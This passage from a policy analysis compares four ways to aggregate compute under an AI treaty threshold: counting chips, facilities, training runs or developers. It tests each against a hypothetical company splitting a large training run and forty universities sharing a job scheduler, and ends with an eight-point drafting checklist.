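Much of the evidence already exists outside the part of Ostrelle that trains models. Company registers show who owns the subsidiaries, and a parent's consolidated accounts normally include their finances. Officials in country A can demand those accounts from the parent. But accounts don't usually show how many hours a chip spent on training, so officials would still rely on the group for the most important number.

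It could also dispute the price per chip-hour. The run takes about 140 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour it costs $281 million, but at $1.05 it costs $147 million and Ostrelle needs no license. Rental prices fall as chips age, and the group would surely find a cheap offer to cite. A limit of 75 million H100-equivalent hours would match a $150 million limit at $2 an hour and avoid the argument over prices.

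Selling shares wouldn't help Ostrelle much. Even if the parent sold enough to lose control of the subsidiaries, the three companies would still count together because they contribute to the same project. Officials would then have to prove the cooperation from payments, messages and transfers of the model, which takes longer than reading a company register.

### Forty universities with one scheduler

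The innocent case is also invented. Forty universities in the same three countries each own 600 H100-equivalents. They share a job scheduler, a program that collects computing jobs from researchers and sends each job to whichever machines are free. In 244 days at 40% utilization, the universities also perform 2 × 10^26 FLOP, spread across 20,000 unrelated jobs that average 10^22 FLOP. Each job runs at a single site.

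None of the four rules affects the universities without an aggregation clause. With one, the results differ a great deal.

The chip clause doesn't affect most of the universities, because each holds 600 chips and sharing a scheduler doesn't change who owns them. It could affect universities owned by the state. If the education ministry in country B owned all 13 there, the clause would treat it as the holder of 7,800 chips, and any university ordering more would need a license. Universities with their own governing boards and budgets should count separately, whoever owns them. Universities that order together for a discount should be able to name the final holder of each chip, so that the clause doesn't treat them as one buyer.

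The facility clause joins all 40 at once, because one system assigns their work. The US remote access rule has a similar weakness, since its description of linked data centers fits sites that share a scheduler better than it fits Ostrelle's training run. The universities can rebut the presumption, since the scheduler keeps a log of every job, but they would have to open 40 institutions' research records to do it. A narrow exemption would spare them:

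> Sites do not count as one data center merely because a scheduler assigns them separate jobs, if no job runs at more than one site and no model receives more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

The scheduler's operator can enforce the condition on sites with a software setting and use the log to prove that it did. The limit per model prevents a group from passing one model from site to site, with only one site working at a time. This limit hardly restricts honest researchers, because one site of 600 chips at 40% utilization would need about 16 months to reach 10^25.

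The training run clause counts by model, so it doesn't combine the universities' totals. Officials looking for violations could still investigate the wrong party. The method that Seferis and Fist propose for cloud records adds up jobs by customer, so the scheduler might appear as one customer that exceeds 10^26 on day 122. The scheduler should therefore pass on the name of the project behind each job.

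The result under the developer clause depends on what "project" means. If officials regard the shared pool as a project, the universities become one developer with $281 million of computing power. If a project means the training of one model, they remain 40 institutions with about $7 million each. The drafter should add a few words defining "project".

A blanket exemption for universities would be simpler but worse. New York's RAISE Act has one for academic research. But these 40 universities own as much hardware as Ostrelle, and nothing prevents them from using it to train one model of the same size. A company could also pay them to do it. The exemptions above depend on how the universities use their chips, so they end if that use changes.

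A much lower threshold would not help the universities either. Ansari cites the researcher Puri's warning that naive changes to compute thresholds, meant to stop attacks with small AI systems, would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses.

A member university in China would create a separate problem, because its researchers could send jobs to all 40 sites. If the sites counted as linked, their access could exceed the limit in the US remote access rule. The scheduler's operator could cap that member's use at 750 H100-equivalents at any moment, just under the limit.

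### The four objects compared

| Question | Chips | Facilities | Training runs | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders count it? | Yes, at the factory and at each sale | Large sites yes, sites of 600 chips with difficulty | No, they depend on records | Companies yes, informal groups with difficulty |
| Does it keep its identity over time? | Yes, through its serial number | The building does, but operators can change its links in minutes | No, developers can pause, copy and merge models | No, owners can found, sell or move companies |
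| What does dividing it cost? | A few more invoices | Little with fast connections, about three times the hardware cost with slow ones | Almost nothing for stages | Some legal fees |
| Can a link between parts be proved? | Yes, if ownership records are honest | A cable yes, joint work only from job records | Only from logs and saved copies | Ownership usually, cooperation with more work |
| How many of the 40 universities does it join by mistake? | None, except where one ministry owns several | All 40 | None | None or all 40, depending on the word "project" |

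The figure for slow connections comes from Rahman's simulation of very small sites that train together over 100-megabit-per-second links. He expects much smaller losses at larger sites, so Ostrelle would pay well under three times as much.

The chip rule applies earliest and leaves the least room for dispute, because each chip has one serial number and is in one place at a time. It also takes the least account of how people use the chips. A hospital that uses 1,100 chips to analyze scans needs the same license as a laboratory that uses 1,100 chips to train a dangerous model. A government could defend this if the license were cheap and quick to get, but not if the rule were a ban.

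Inspectors can visit a facility, and a facility rule covers whoever uses the machines there, including customers who own no chips. But a definition of a link broad enough to cover Ostrelle will also cover many ordinary networks, and their number is growing now that companies sell linked sites as a service.

The danger arises from the training run, so a rule on runs fits it most closely. The rule gave the right result in both cases without an exemption. But outsiders cannot count runs after they finish, so the rule depends on the developer's own logs and works less well if the developer falsifies them.

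Under a developer rule, the number of sites, stages and models makes no difference. The rule would also cover methods of splitting that no drafter has thought of, provided the same group pays for them. But a company is the cheapest of the four regulated objects to create or abandon, and a government laboratory may not be a company at all.

These weaknesses only partly overlap, which is a reason to combine the rules. Under the chip clause, country A would learn that one group was collecting thousands of chips, and the training run clause would determine what the group could do with them. Together they cover Ostrelle and leave nearly all the universities alone. The facility clause would then work better as a reason for inspectors to ask questions than as a reason to require a license. The main remaining gap is rented computing power, where officials would need cloud providers to identify the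 people behind each account.

### A checklist for drafters

Both cases are worth running through any draft before anyone signs it. Eight points decided the results above.

1. Unit. Choose one that doesn't depend on prices or model names, such as H100-equivalents for chips and FLOP for training. Specify whether a total exactly at the threshold is above it. Ostrelle planned its stages so that two of them add up to exactly 10^26.

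2. Period. Chips need no period if the clause counts everything the owner still holds. Training compute should count over the model's whole life. If a yearly figure is unavoidable, use any twelve months instead of the calendar year.

3. Persons. Cover control, cooperation and leasing. Put the definition in the agreement itself, because a government can suspend a national regulation, as the Bureau of Industry and Security did with its affiliates rule.

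4. Link. Name the fact that joins the parts, such as work on the same model, and list what doesn't join them, such as a shared scheduler or a backup service.

5. Presumption and rebuttal. Specify which facts trigger the presumption, which records can rebut it and how long the operator has. Time matters, because Ostrelle needs only 244 days. If it had 90 days to answer and 90 more to appeal, it would have 64 days of training left when officials reached a decision. Joint use of the sites should stop until the operator has answered.

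6. Record keeper. Find someone other than the regulated party. Under the January 2026 chip rule of the Bureau of Industry and Security, an independent laboratory has to check the technical capabilities of every shipment before it leaves the United States. Scher and colleagues would have both the sending and the receiving government coordinate with the treaty's technical body on custody and receipt, which produces two accounts of each international transfer. They also give governments 120 days to submit a register of clusters. Ostrelle could almost finish two of its four stages in that time, so large training runs should stop while governments compile the register.

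7. Inspection right. It has to include sites below the threshold. If inspectors could visit only licensed facilities, they could not enter any of Ostrelle's 40. If Anyone Builds It's *Article X* would let the treaty's inspection agency visit a suspected site on credible information about dangerous AI activities, and let governments request such visits. It would also oblige them to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection. Someone who maintains several of the sites may be the likeliest source of that information.

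8. Revision. Barnett gives two conditions for a training threshold to work. Advanced models must still need large, monitored clusters, and models below the threshold must still be harmless. The agreement should require a review when either condition is in doubt, as well as at fixed dates. At the threefold yearly improvement in training methods that Rahman cites for today's unregulated field, Ostrelle could match its model a year later with about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP. That is below 10^26 even with all four stages added together.
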